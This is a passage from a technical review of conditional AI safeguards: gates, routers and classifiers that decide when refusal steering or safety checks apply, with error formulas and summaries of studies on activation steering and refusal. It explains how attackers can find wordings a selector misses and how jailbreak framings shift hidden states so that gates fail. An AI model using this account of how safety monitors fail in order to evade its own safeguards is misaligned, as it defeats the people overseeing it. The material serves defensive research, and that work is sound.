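# Routing errors in conditional AI safeguards

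## How a working safeguard fails when it is not selected

Many safeguards on AI systems act on only some inputs. Such a safeguard is a conditional intervention, and the component that decides whether to apply it, or which one to apply, is its selector. A selector that makes a yes-or-no decision is a gate, and one that chooses among several models or safeguards is a router. A selector can be as simple as a threshold on one number read from a model's internal activity, or it can be a separate AI model trained to recognise dangerous requests. Protection depends on the selector as much as on the safeguard, because even a safeguard that works every time it runs has no effect on requests where the selector doesn't apply it.

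One example is conditional steering. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) push a language model towards refusing by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its internal activations, but only when those activations resemble the ones that harmful prompts produce. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade for Anthropic's models, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and one that uses more runs only on the exchanges that the first one flags. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback. When a classifier flags a biology question put to the model Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to the less capable Opus 5.

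### Why designers do not protect everything

Applying every safeguard to every request would eliminate selection errors, but nearly all of the burden, including the extra computation, would fall on harmless requests, which usually far outnumber harmful ones. An earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that this limited its practical use. In one of their cascades, only about a tenth of the traffic reached the more computationally intensive classifier.

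Steering takes little compute, but it changes answers that needed no changing. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a small chat model with the refusal vector always on refused to name two countries that use the euro. Other losses are harder to spot than a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that earlier steering methods badly degraded performance on mathematics benchmarks. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), steering was meant to make a model report that a problem had no solution, but when applied everywhere, it made the model give up on problems it could have solved. A gate that allowed steering only when a probe (a small classifier reading the model's activations) passed a confidence threshold removed most of that damage.

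*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) found that gating corrections to models that use software tools improved the net result on some models and worsened it on others. On Qwen2.5-7B, the net gain was 79 with the gate and 94 without it, presumably because the gate withheld corrections that would have helped.

### Three ways to choose wrongly

A missed activation is a false negative, meaning that the selector did not apply the safeguard to a case that needed it. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful queries while raising almost no false alarms. It would have looked excellent to anyone who measured only false alarms.

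A false activation, or false positive, occurs when the selector applies a safeguard that the case did not need. OpenAI warns in *Cyber Safety* that requests from developers doing security work, or similar work, may be rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

The remaining error, a wrong branch, can occur only when a system has at least two safeguards. The case needs protection, but the selector applies a safeguard meant for a different kind of case. Suppose an assistant has a flat refusal for weapons requests and a supportive reply with crisis contacts for people in distress. If the selector sends a distressed person to the flat refusal, a safeguard has run, but the person does not get the help the designers intended.

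Lowering a classifier's activation threshold reduces missed activations but increases false ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, so it deliberately sets them to fire on some requests that are probably benign as well. It calls this extra band a "safety margin". A better classifier can ease the trade-off. After rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks and checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research.

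### How much harm gets through

Consider the harmful requests alone, and a single safeguard that is either on or off. Let $r$ be selector recall, the share of cases needing the safeguard in which the selector applies it. Let $h_1$ be the share of requests that succeed in doing harm with the safeguard on, and $h_0$ the share that succeed with it off. The overall harm rate is

$$R = r \cdot h_1 + (1 - r) \cdot h_0$$

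In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful. The safeguard stops 99% of the harmful requests it receives, so $h_1 = 0.01$. Selector recall is 90%, and a harmful request that reaches no safeguard always succeeds, so $h_0 = 1$. The selector sends 900 harmful requests to the safeguard, which lets 9 through. The other 100 never reach it and all succeed, for a total of 109, compared with 10 under perfect selection.

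| Selector recall | Safeguard stops | Harmful requests that succeed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 109 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 101 |
| 90% | 100% | 100 |
| 91% | 99% | 99 |
| 95% | 99% | 60 |
| 100% | 99% | 10 |

Making the safeguard ten times better saves about eight requests, and making it perfect saves nine. Raising selector recall by one percentage point saves slightly more than nine, because improving the safeguard alone can never bring $R$ below $(1 - r) \cdot h_0$.

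The example is pessimistic in assuming that every unprotected request succeeds. Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and if the model stopped 80% of what the selector missed, the total would be 29. But the example understates the risk from an attacker who looks for the selector's blind spots. Selector recall is an average over the harmful requests that arrive, and an attacker who finds a wording the selector misses can use only that wording, which brings $r$ close to zero for that attacker.

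Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use a similar formula in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They studied an AI agent that handles airline bookings, and added gates that check each proposed change against company policy before it goes through. They say the overall gain is roughly the share of cases in which a gate fires multiplied by the gain in those cases. Gates fired on 26 of 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points, so the formula gives an overall gain of about 10 points. The measured gain was 12.4 points. The difference came from tasks on which no gate fired, where the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

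If the gate also fires on 1% of the other 999,000 requests, it flags 9,990 benign requests and 900 harmful ones, so only about 8% of its activations are correct. This is the base-rate effect, in which even a small error rate on common cases can make false detections far outnumber correct ones when the detector's target is rare. The false activation rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the activations to be correct.

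Test sets tend to hide the effect because they often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. On such a set, 99% of this gate's activations would be correct. The figure falls to 91% when one request in ten is harmful, and to 48% when one in a hundred is. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixed language, makes the same point about its own results and recalculates them for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of requests are harmful.

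Whether 8% is too high depends on what an activation does. If it triggers a refusal, nearly ten thousand people lose an answer for no reason. If it triggers a second check by a better classifier, most of them will never notice, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could let their first stage flag so much.

### The routing gap

With several kinds of harm and several safeguards, the formula needs a sum over case types $c$ and over the choices $k$ open to the selector:

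$$R = \sum_c p(c) \sum_k P(k \mid c) \cdot h(c, k)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of traffic of type $c$, $P(k \mid c)$ is the probability that the selector makes choice $k$ for that type, and $h(c,k)$ is the average harm that follows. $R$ is now the average harm per request across all traffic, so the 109 successes in the example become 0.000109. The longer formula accounts for cases where the selector chooses the wrong branch, which a count of activations would record as successes.

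The routing gap is the difference between the harm of the real system and that of the same system with a selector that always chooses correctly:

$$G = R - \sum_c p(c) \min_k h(c, k)$$

In the worked example, the gap is 99 requests per million if false activations are counted as harmless. They must do some harm, because otherwise the best selector would always leave the safeguard on. If a false activation is one hundredth as bad as a harmful request that succeeds, the 9,990 false activations add about 100 to the gap, roughly as much as missed activations do.

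Researchers who route questions between language models use the same standard of comparison. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines an "oracle router", which sends each prompt to the model with the best expected result on it. Because expected results are estimated from a limited number of noisy runs, picking the highest estimate tends to overstate the oracle's performance. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many of them had similar accuracy, far below the oracle's. These routers were meant to get correct answers rather than ensure safety, but like many safety selectors, they have to choose before any model has responded.

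A better selector may close very little of the gap. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that an oracle gap proves only that a right choice was available, not that any rule could have identified it in advance. The routing gap is therefore the most that better selection could recover. In some cases, there is independent evidence that the necessary information was available. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) cuts off records of an agent's actions before the first openly unethical step and tests whether models and people can predict that one is coming. Three purpose-built safety models averaged between 0.175 and 0.261 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Human readers, excluding the weakest, averaged 0.907 on a sample of the records.

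### Why the failure stays hidden

Engineers usually want to know first whether a safeguard works, and the natural way to find out is to test it with the safeguard switched on. This measures $h_1$ but gives no information about $r$. It can also give a misleading estimate of $h_1$, because the test includes cases that the selector would never have sent to the safeguard.

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a tiny language model of 25.7 million parameters that gave wrong answers to problems in which a correlation is misleading about cause and effect. Without a detector, transplanting internal activations from a corrected run restored about 89% of the desired behaviour. Xun then built a deployable version, in which a probe decided when to apply a steering direction. The probe raised no false alarms on the validation cases during calibration. In the final test, it fired on about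 7% of ordinary outputs, which needed no correction, but on none of the 2,400 outputs that did, so the system answered those problems exactly as it would have without the safeguard.

Xun first thought the steering disturbed the model without helping it, and learned that it had never run only by checking the records of individual outputs. When Xun removed the gate and steered every time, the answers improved but stayed far from the target, so the steering was also weak, which could not be seen while the gate was blocking it. This was one very small model on an artificial task, and the 0 in 2,400 should not be taken as typical. The mistaken diagnosis is easier to imagine happening elsewhere, and Xun recommends that anyone using a gate report how often it fires on the cases it was built for.

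Overall accuracy can also hide routing errors. The gate in the worked example handles 99.0% of the million requests correctly, but a gate that never fires would score 99.9%. *HINTBench* (2026) tested guard models on records of agents' behaviour and found that three of them rarely fired, recognising 91–100% of the safe records but only 0.25–10.5% of the unsafe ones. The most accurate model, at 73%, had the opposite fault. It labelled nearly everything unsafe and recognised only 7% of the safe records. Totals can also conceal differences in individual cases. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, two methods of correcting the same model had almost identical overall results but differed materially in where the decisions they changed ended up.

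In the example, a log of the safeguard's activations would hold 10,890 entries, and a reviewer could find every false activation by checking them. The 100 requests that should have activated the safeguard but didn't would be among the 989,110 with no entry, roughly one in 9,900. Complaints won't reveal them either, because people who wanted something harmful and received it have no reason to complain. Reddy and colleagues' airline agent had a similar problem before they added gates. 78% of its observed failures left the booking database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

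### One problem or several

A threshold inside a network, a chain of classifiers and a switch between two commercial models have few mechanisms in common. We treat them as one routing problem by choice, and doing so is useful only to the extent that the selector controls the outcome in each.

Sometimes a safeguard's success depends mostly on its gate, the component that decides when to apply it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, steered models towards refusal whenever a probe flagged the prompt as harmful. On Falcon-Mamba, this cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, from 98% to 5%. A much cruder system, which returned a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired, did equally well. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found more mixed results with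 agents that ask unnecessary questions. They concluded that "selectivity lives in the gate" and advise builders to invest there. Yet on one model, with the gate unchanged, one steering direction cut the simulated burden on a human overseer by 89% and another by 63%, so the choice of steering direction still mattered a good deal.

The routing view looks weakest for mixture-of-experts models, in which a built-in router sends each token, or fragment of text, through a few of many sub-networks called experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) suggests that more of the refusal behaviour is controlled outside the expert layers than within them. If so, even a perfect router would not control much of the refusal behaviour in those models. In all but one of the models tested, routing statistics were also a poor guide to which experts would yield an effective steering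 direction.

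## Steering a model only when a condition is detected

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Engineers usually begin with two sets of examples, one showing the behaviour they want and one showing its opposite. They run the model on both sets, average the hidden states of each at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector $v$, and the system adds a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$ as the model writes:

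$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

If the strength $\alpha$ is too low, little changes, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The formula does not depend on the prompt, so it adds a refusal vector at the same strength for a question about currencies as for one about explosives.

### The original switch

In 2024, Lee and colleagues added a switch to this formula. Their method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ is an ordinary steering vector, in this case for refusal. The condition vector $c$ stands for a class of prompts, such as harmful ones, and serves only for detection. The update becomes

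$$h \leftarrow h + f(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)) \cdot \alpha \cdot v$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the hidden state that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The function $f$ equals 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. Written out, the similarity reduces to

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

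so the gate measures how closely the hidden state lines up with a single axis. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a tanh function, which changes the exact value.

The condition vector for harm comes from 4,050 harmful prompts that a model wrote, 90 in each of 45 categories, each paired with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The model to be steered is run on every prompt, its hidden states are averaged over all the tokens of each prompt, and the overall mean is subtracted. The condition vector is the first principal component of these averages, the direction along which they vary most. Since the two halves of the data differ mainly in harmfulness, this direction should separate them, though nothing in the procedure guarantees it. The refusal vector comes from a similar calculation on harmless instructions followed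 by the opening words of either a refusal or a compliant answer. Here the averages cover only those opening words, which keeps the topic of the instruction out of the vector.

A grid search then tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeps the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose layer 7 and a gate that fired when the similarity fell below 0.048, so harmful prompts were the ones less similar to the "harmful" axis. This can happen because the search selects only for how well the threshold separates the two classes, and the direction of comparison can differ from layer to layer. The engineers choose the strength of the refusal vector, and the layers that receive it, by hand. Once the gate fires, the system adds the refusal vector at every later step of the answer.

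Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 unseen harmful prompts and 500 unseen harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates for three of their seven models.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

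Without the gate, the refusal vector raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. With the gate, the three models' refusal rates came close to those of Llama 2 Chat 13B, a model with extensive safety training. That model refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

These rates combine the gate's errors with those of the steering. Hermes 2 Pro still failed to refuse 16.7% of the harmful prompts, and this figure doesn't separate prompts the gate missed from prompts where the refusal vector failed. The harmful test prompts came from the same list of 45 categories as the training prompts, which is the easiest case for a detector. On harmless prompts, CAST added 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points of refusals, at least twice the 0.38% of real traffic that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused.

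Conditions can also be combined. Lee and colleagues extracted separate vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. A rule such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, refuse" applies when either similarity passes its threshold, and each check can run at the layer where it works best. Reversing the comparison negates a condition, so "if not health, refuse" turns a general model into one that answers only health questions.

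Negation also changes what happens to unfamiliar prompts. A prompt unlike anything in the training data probably won't trigger "if harmful, refuse", but it will trigger "if not health, refuse". In the experiments, negated rules continued to work on four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted category was distinctive, so restricting a model to hate speech (useful only as a test) was more successful than restricting it to legal opinions.

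Subtracting the refusal vector removes refusals for a chosen category. When Lee and colleagues combined rules that removed refusals with rules that added them, the added refusals often became weaker, apparently because some of the rules conflicted. Adding more training prompts also stopped helping fairly soon, presumably because such a gate depends on distinctions already present in the model's activations.

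### From a switch to a dial

A hard threshold treats a prompt that falls just short of it in the same way as one that is nowhere near. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the switch with a dial that has its own setting for every token. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each steered layer to separate undesired text, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text. Its output $g(t)$, a probability between 0 and 1, sets how much steering the hidden state $t$ of each token receives:

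$$t \leftarrow (1 - g(t)) \cdot t + g(t) \cdot T(t)$$

Here $T$ is any steering method. The token is unchanged at $g = 0$ and gets the full change at $g = 1$. In the toxicity experiments, 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones were enough to train the classifiers. Nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, so the classifiers learn from averages over whole sentences, but they then have to classify single tokens.

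One of the paper's demonstrations shows how a false activation affects ordinary text. The researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a stand-in for toxic content, and had it continue from the words "Once upon a time". The unsteered model wrote about an old man who lived in a forest and had two sons. With steering always on, it continued, "I had to create an instance of the 'User' class". With DSAS at twice the steering strength, it wrote about an old man who had many children and loved them very much.

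The researchers compared how much each method could reduce toxic output within fixed limits on damage to the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. In the table, CAA steers with a simple difference of averages, while LinEAS uses a transformation learned jointly across all the steered layers.

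| Toxic output | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, always on | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

On all three models, DSAS improved both ways of steering and beat MERA, a related method that can abstain from steering. But a gate doesn't guarantee a better result, because what is added matters as well as when it is added. On Gemma 2, CAST left three times as much toxic output as CAA with no gate, and on the larger Qwen model it did better than LinEAS with DSAS.

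The two designs also fail differently. When a CAST gate misses a prompt, the model gets no steering. A DSAS classifier that has learned nothing outputs about 0.5 everywhere, so every token gets about half the steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because the system falls back to something like ordinary steering. Each safeguard would have to be tested to see whether half the steering is enough to prevent a harmful answer.

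### Gating individual dimensions

Once CAST or DSAS is active, it pushes every coordinate of the hidden state. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that this is more than the task requires. Many coordinates carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, and others may already have the values that go with good behaviour, so pushing them can only disturb the model. GAPS, published in September 2026, multiplies the steering vector by two masks made of zeros and ones:

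$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, g(h) \, \big(m^{\mathrm{sep}} \odot m^{\mathrm{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The term $g(h)$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

The separability mask $m^{\mathrm{sep}}$ is fixed in advance. For each coordinate, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that a randomly chosen undesired example has a higher value than a randomly chosen desired one. A probability of 0.5 means the coordinate carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the mask keeps coordinates whose estimate is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The posterior mask $m^{\mathrm{post}}$ changes from token to token. It uses two bell curves for each coordinate, one fitted to the coordinate's values in the undesired examples and the other to its values in the desired ones. The mask allows steering only where the current value is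 more likely under the undesired curve.

On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering and 3.52% with DSAS. Adding both masks cut the figure to 0.48%, under the same kind of limits on damage as in the DSAS experiments. The posterior mask accounted for most of the improvement. It selects the coordinates that are currently expressing a behaviour, and it outperformed the separability mask, which selects those that can express it, in seven of eight settings. On the smaller Qwen-3 1.7B, 4.06% of continuations were toxic with DSAS alone, 2.32% with both masks, and 1.86% with the posterior mask by itself.

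The formula multiplies everything by $g(h)$, so the masks have no effect when the outer gate is closed, and GAPS cannot recover a prompt that CAST has missed. GAPS does make each activation less damaging, which allows stronger steering within the same limits.

The posterior mask also assumes that undesired and desired content are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, undesired content is the likelier explanation of a value $x$ when

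$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{undesired})}{p(x \mid \text{desired})} > \frac{p(\text{desired})}{p(\text{undesired})}$$

With equal odds, the right-hand side is 1. In the earlier example of a million requests, 9,990 harmless requests and 900 harmful ones set off the gate, so the ratio would have to exceed about 11. Fereidouni and colleagues note that users with mostly harmless traffic could adjust the odds, and that users facing attackers might want to adjust them the other way, but they leave the effect of these adjustments to future work.

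### Choosing among several corrections

In the methods described so far, the selector either applies or withholds a single correction. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, doubt that one correction can suit every input. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, that a model had answered wrongly. For each question, they compared the model's activations on the right answer with those on the wrong answer it had picked. The size and direction of the difference varied widely between questions.

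The MARI system has several small correction modules, called adapters, at one point in the network. During training, each example updates only the adapter that already does best on it, so the adapters come to specialise. An extra term prevents the same adapter from being selected every time. In use, the right answer is unknown, so the router tries each adapter and picks the one that gives the most confident prediction, measured as the lowest entropy. This rule has a weakness on a test of misconceptions, because a model can be very confident about something false.

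Yu and colleagues give a bound on what routing mistakes can cost. Let $\eta$ be the share of cases in which the router picks an adapter other than the best one, and let $L$ be the largest possible loss on any case. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{router}} \le R_{\mathrm{best}} + L \cdot \eta$$

The router adds to the loss only when it chooses the wrong adapter, and then by at most $L$. The difference $R_{\mathrm{router}} - R_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the routing gap for the choice of adapter. Several adapters are therefore sure to beat a single one if the gain from specialising exceeds $L \cdot \eta$. This bound is pessimistic because the second-best adapter will often be nearly as good as the best.

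MARI also has a gate that decides whether to intervene at all. The system injects a small test change and measures how far it shifts the hidden states in the layers that follow:

$$E(x) = \operatorname{median}_m \big\lVert h^{(m)}_{\mathrm{test}}(x) - h^{(m)}(x) \big\rVert$$

Yu and colleagues call this quantity energy. If $E(x)$ reaches a threshold, the input gets a correction, and otherwise the model runs unmodified. As printed, the instructions for setting the threshold contradict this rule. Under them, about 90% of the inputs that need no correction would score at or above the threshold and be corrected anyway. One of the two inequalities is presumably reversed, and anyone rebuilding the gate would need to check which. Yu and colleagues report that results improved on TruthfulQA, a bias benchmark and safety benchmarks, and that general knowledge scores held steady or improved.

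Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) use routing in a stranger way in *Dialectics of Alignment*. They wanted a model that answers sensitive questions informatively without giving dangerous details, and they built it out of components trained to give harmful answers. Their system, SafeMoE, is unrelated to the defence of the same name that protects mixture-of-experts models during fine-tuning.

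The researchers first trained a set of LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a frozen model, on unsafe answers, with each adapter serving as the expert for one category of harm. They then froze the experts and trained routers on just 800 safe and informative answers, 200 from each of four categories. GPT-4 wrote those answers, but it refused outright about 75% of the time, so the researchers had to prompt it repeatedly. For every token, the router at each layer picks two experts and adds a weighted mix of their outputs to the ordinary computation.

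The base model, Mistral-7B, answered 17.4% of the harmful test prompts safely, as judged by GPT-4o. The largest version of SafeMoE answered 90.8% safely, and the average informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. The researchers also tested whether the unsafe training was needed. When they replaced the unsafe answers with a stock refusal and trained new experts, the system refused nearly everything. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the 800 good answers left it about as unsafe as before.

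The routers seem to have learned a general way of combining the experts to produce safe answers, rather than matching topics to experts. A version with experts for only four categories gave safe answers to about 83% of prompts in those categories and about 87% in other categories.

SafeMoE always applies its experts, so when its router fails, the user gets a mix of experts that learned only from harmful answers. With CAST, the user gets the ordinary model if the gate fails. SafeMoE's routing errors may not make a base model as unsafe as Mistral-7B much worse, but adding the same experts to a model that already refuses well would make its safety depend more on correct routing.

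### What the gate contributes

Bosco and Srinivasan tested the same steering both always on and gated by a detector. On the model Falcon-Mamba, both versions let through 5.0% of jailbreaks that used an injected prefix, 30.0% of those that used role-play and 16.5% of those that used a fictional frame. On harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous, always-on steering refused 86.0%, while gated steering refused 12.0%, the same rate as the model with no defence. Since the jailbreak figures match, the detector can't have missed many of the attacks that steering could stop.

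The 12.0% is a best case, because the harmless prompts came from the same distribution as the detector's training data. On OR-Bench-hard, a separate collection of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, the gated system refused 46.3%. The detector fired wrongly on 21% of those questions, which is a high rate, though the model's own tendency to refuse must account for much of the rest. An early version of the detector also reacted to jailbreak templates themselves, firing on 78% of harmless prompts wrapped in one. Adding such prompts to the training data reduced that figure to zero, but a similar fix failed at one of the two steering sites in another of the models studied.

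In that system, the gate makes one decision per prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan avoided token-by-token decisions because the detector would keep flagging the tokens that follow a flagged prompt, and the repeated steering would push the answer further and further towards refusal. DSAS does decide at every token, but its steering weakens as the activations move away from the undesired region.

A conditional safeguard can fail even when its gate works, if the steering vector is bad. Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba with the same detector as their own system. This version took its refusal vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, while their own system took its vector from a layer's output before that addition. The judge scored every attack on the CAST version as a success, but only about a tenth of the answers were coherent.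 The rest were repetitive text that the judge counted as compliance. On harmless prompts, where the gate stayed closed, the model wrote normally.

Zavattari and colleagues found a similar division of labour in their study of agents that ask needless questions. Their gate opens only when one probe indicates that the request is clear and another indicates that the model is about to ask for clarification anyway. The system then changes a single coordinate of the hidden state, once, at the point where the model commits to asking or acting. On Qwen2.5-3B, they ran 200 new episodes with each of three random seeds, and failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The agent stopped asking only two to four of the roughly 93 questions it was right to ask. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse with every seed.

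The researchers also kept the gate but replaced the steering direction with each of two controls, one random and one that captured only the style of asking. Neither had any effect on Qwen, so steering at the right moment doesn't work without a suitable direction. On a Gemma model, however, the style direction outperformed the intended one. The failures were unneeded questions, identified by a rule-based program standing in for a human supervisor, so the result is better evidence about how gates work than about resistance to misuse.

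This gate also works only if the model's activations contain the right information. In four of the five model families that Zavattari and colleagues studied, a probe could detect that a request was clear even when the model asked a needless clarifying question. In the fifth, Phi-4, the needless questions tended to come when the internal signal was close to "ambiguous". A gate that acts only when the signal indicates a clear request would be more likely to miss those cases.

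### When the prompts change

Steering that looks precise on familiar prompts can do damage on unfamiliar ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) define specificity as the degree to which steering changes only what it should, and distinguish three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated skills. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless questions should still refuse harmful ones. Robustness specificity means that steering still preserves this related behaviour when the inputs change, such as under a jailbreak. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed had tested robustness specificity, although stress tests such as FaithSteer-BENCH now exist.

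One study used five steering methods to reduce needless refusals in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, to help the steered models keep refusing such requests. The study then scored safety from 0 to 1 on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 combinations of a harmful request and a jailbreak prompt.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change after steering | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change after steering |
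|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Most methods reduced needless refusals and left general ability roughly intact. The loss of safety was usually small on plain harmful requests, but under jailbreaks all five methods made all four models less safe. The methods that reduced needless refusals most also tended to reduce safety most. On Llama 8B, partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to preserve proper refusals, gave the largest improvement on the harder set of harmless questions but still lost 0.25 in safety under jailbreaks.

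In a second experiment, unrelated to refusal, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so, and still answered correctly when they had no document, but they became more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading passages.

To find out why safety fell under jailbreaks, the researchers plotted the hidden states of Qwen 7B. Harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

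None of these methods had a gate. Adding one might help, but most of the gates described above read the same kind of hidden state, and a gate trained only on plain harmful requests is likely to misclassify a disguised one as harmless. A CAST rule that adds refusal would then fail to activate. Training the detector on disguised requests, as Bosco and Srinivasan did, handles the disguises in the training set, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that such tuning would work against new attacks.

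### When a false activation weakens refusal

If the steering makes the model more willing to answer, the same mistake becomes a false activation, and a dangerous one. Consider a gate that should apply such steering only to harmless prompts. On Llama 8B, one of the methods lowered safety under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.25, so the average harm score rose from 0.45 to 0.75. If the gate wrongly fires on a share $q$ of the disguised harmful prompts, and the steering does its average damage on each of them, the harm score is

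$$H = 0.45 + 0.30\,q$$

At $q = 0.5$ it reaches 0.60. The overlap in hidden states suggests that $q$ could be high. Engineers setting the threshold for a gate like this cannot treat false activations as just a nuisance to users, as they might with a gate that adds refusals.

Goyal and Daumé steered models directly toward compliance, so the drop in refusals is not very surprising. Their results don't show that steering for an unrelated purpose, such as a friendlier tone, would have the same effect. Zavattari and colleagues' gate, a milder example with a different aim, was meant to stop their agent from asking needless questions, but it sometimes fired when a request really was ambiguous. Out of about 100 ambiguous requests with each seed, the number on which the agent went ahead without asking rose from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9.

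## Whether trained refusals depend on routing inside the model

The steering methods above add a gate to a finished model. Most refusals come from training instead, which can produce something that works like a gate even though nobody builds one. If a model detects a sensitive request in one step and triggers a refusal in another, the refusal is a conditional intervention. A model that has learned how to refuse can then still fail to do so because of a missed activation.

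### A trigger for refusals

Models that detect the same sensitive topic can respond to it differently. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) starts from an earlier study of four models that answered questions about Chinese politics. In all four, a probe identified the sensitive questions with 94–99% accuracy, even on topics absent from the probe's training data. Yet Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time.

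Frank searched for the components that turn detection into refusal, mainly among attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The experiments use pairs of prompts that share a structure but differ in sensitivity. One pair consists of questions about what happened in 1989 at Tiananmen Square and at the Berlin Wall. Another matches a request for help stealing a car with a question about replacing an ignition switch. The main results come from sets of 120 pairs.

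To test whether a head is necessary, Frank runs the model on the sensitive prompt but replaces the head's activations with those it produces on the harmless twin. If the head helps to trigger refusal, the model should lean towards an ordinary answer. To test whether the head is sufficient, Frank runs the model on the harmless prompt with the head's activations from the sensitive one, which should make the model lean away from an ordinary answer.

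In both tests, Frank feeds the model a fixed answer to the harmless prompt and measures how improbable that answer is under the model, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The answer is less probable after the sensitive prompt than after the harmless one, and the table gives the share of this gap that swapping a single head accounts for. A head that passes both tests is a candidate for the gate, the component that starts a refusal. A head that is necessary but not sufficient is more likely to be an amplifier, which strengthens the signal once something else has started it.

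| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weaken without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

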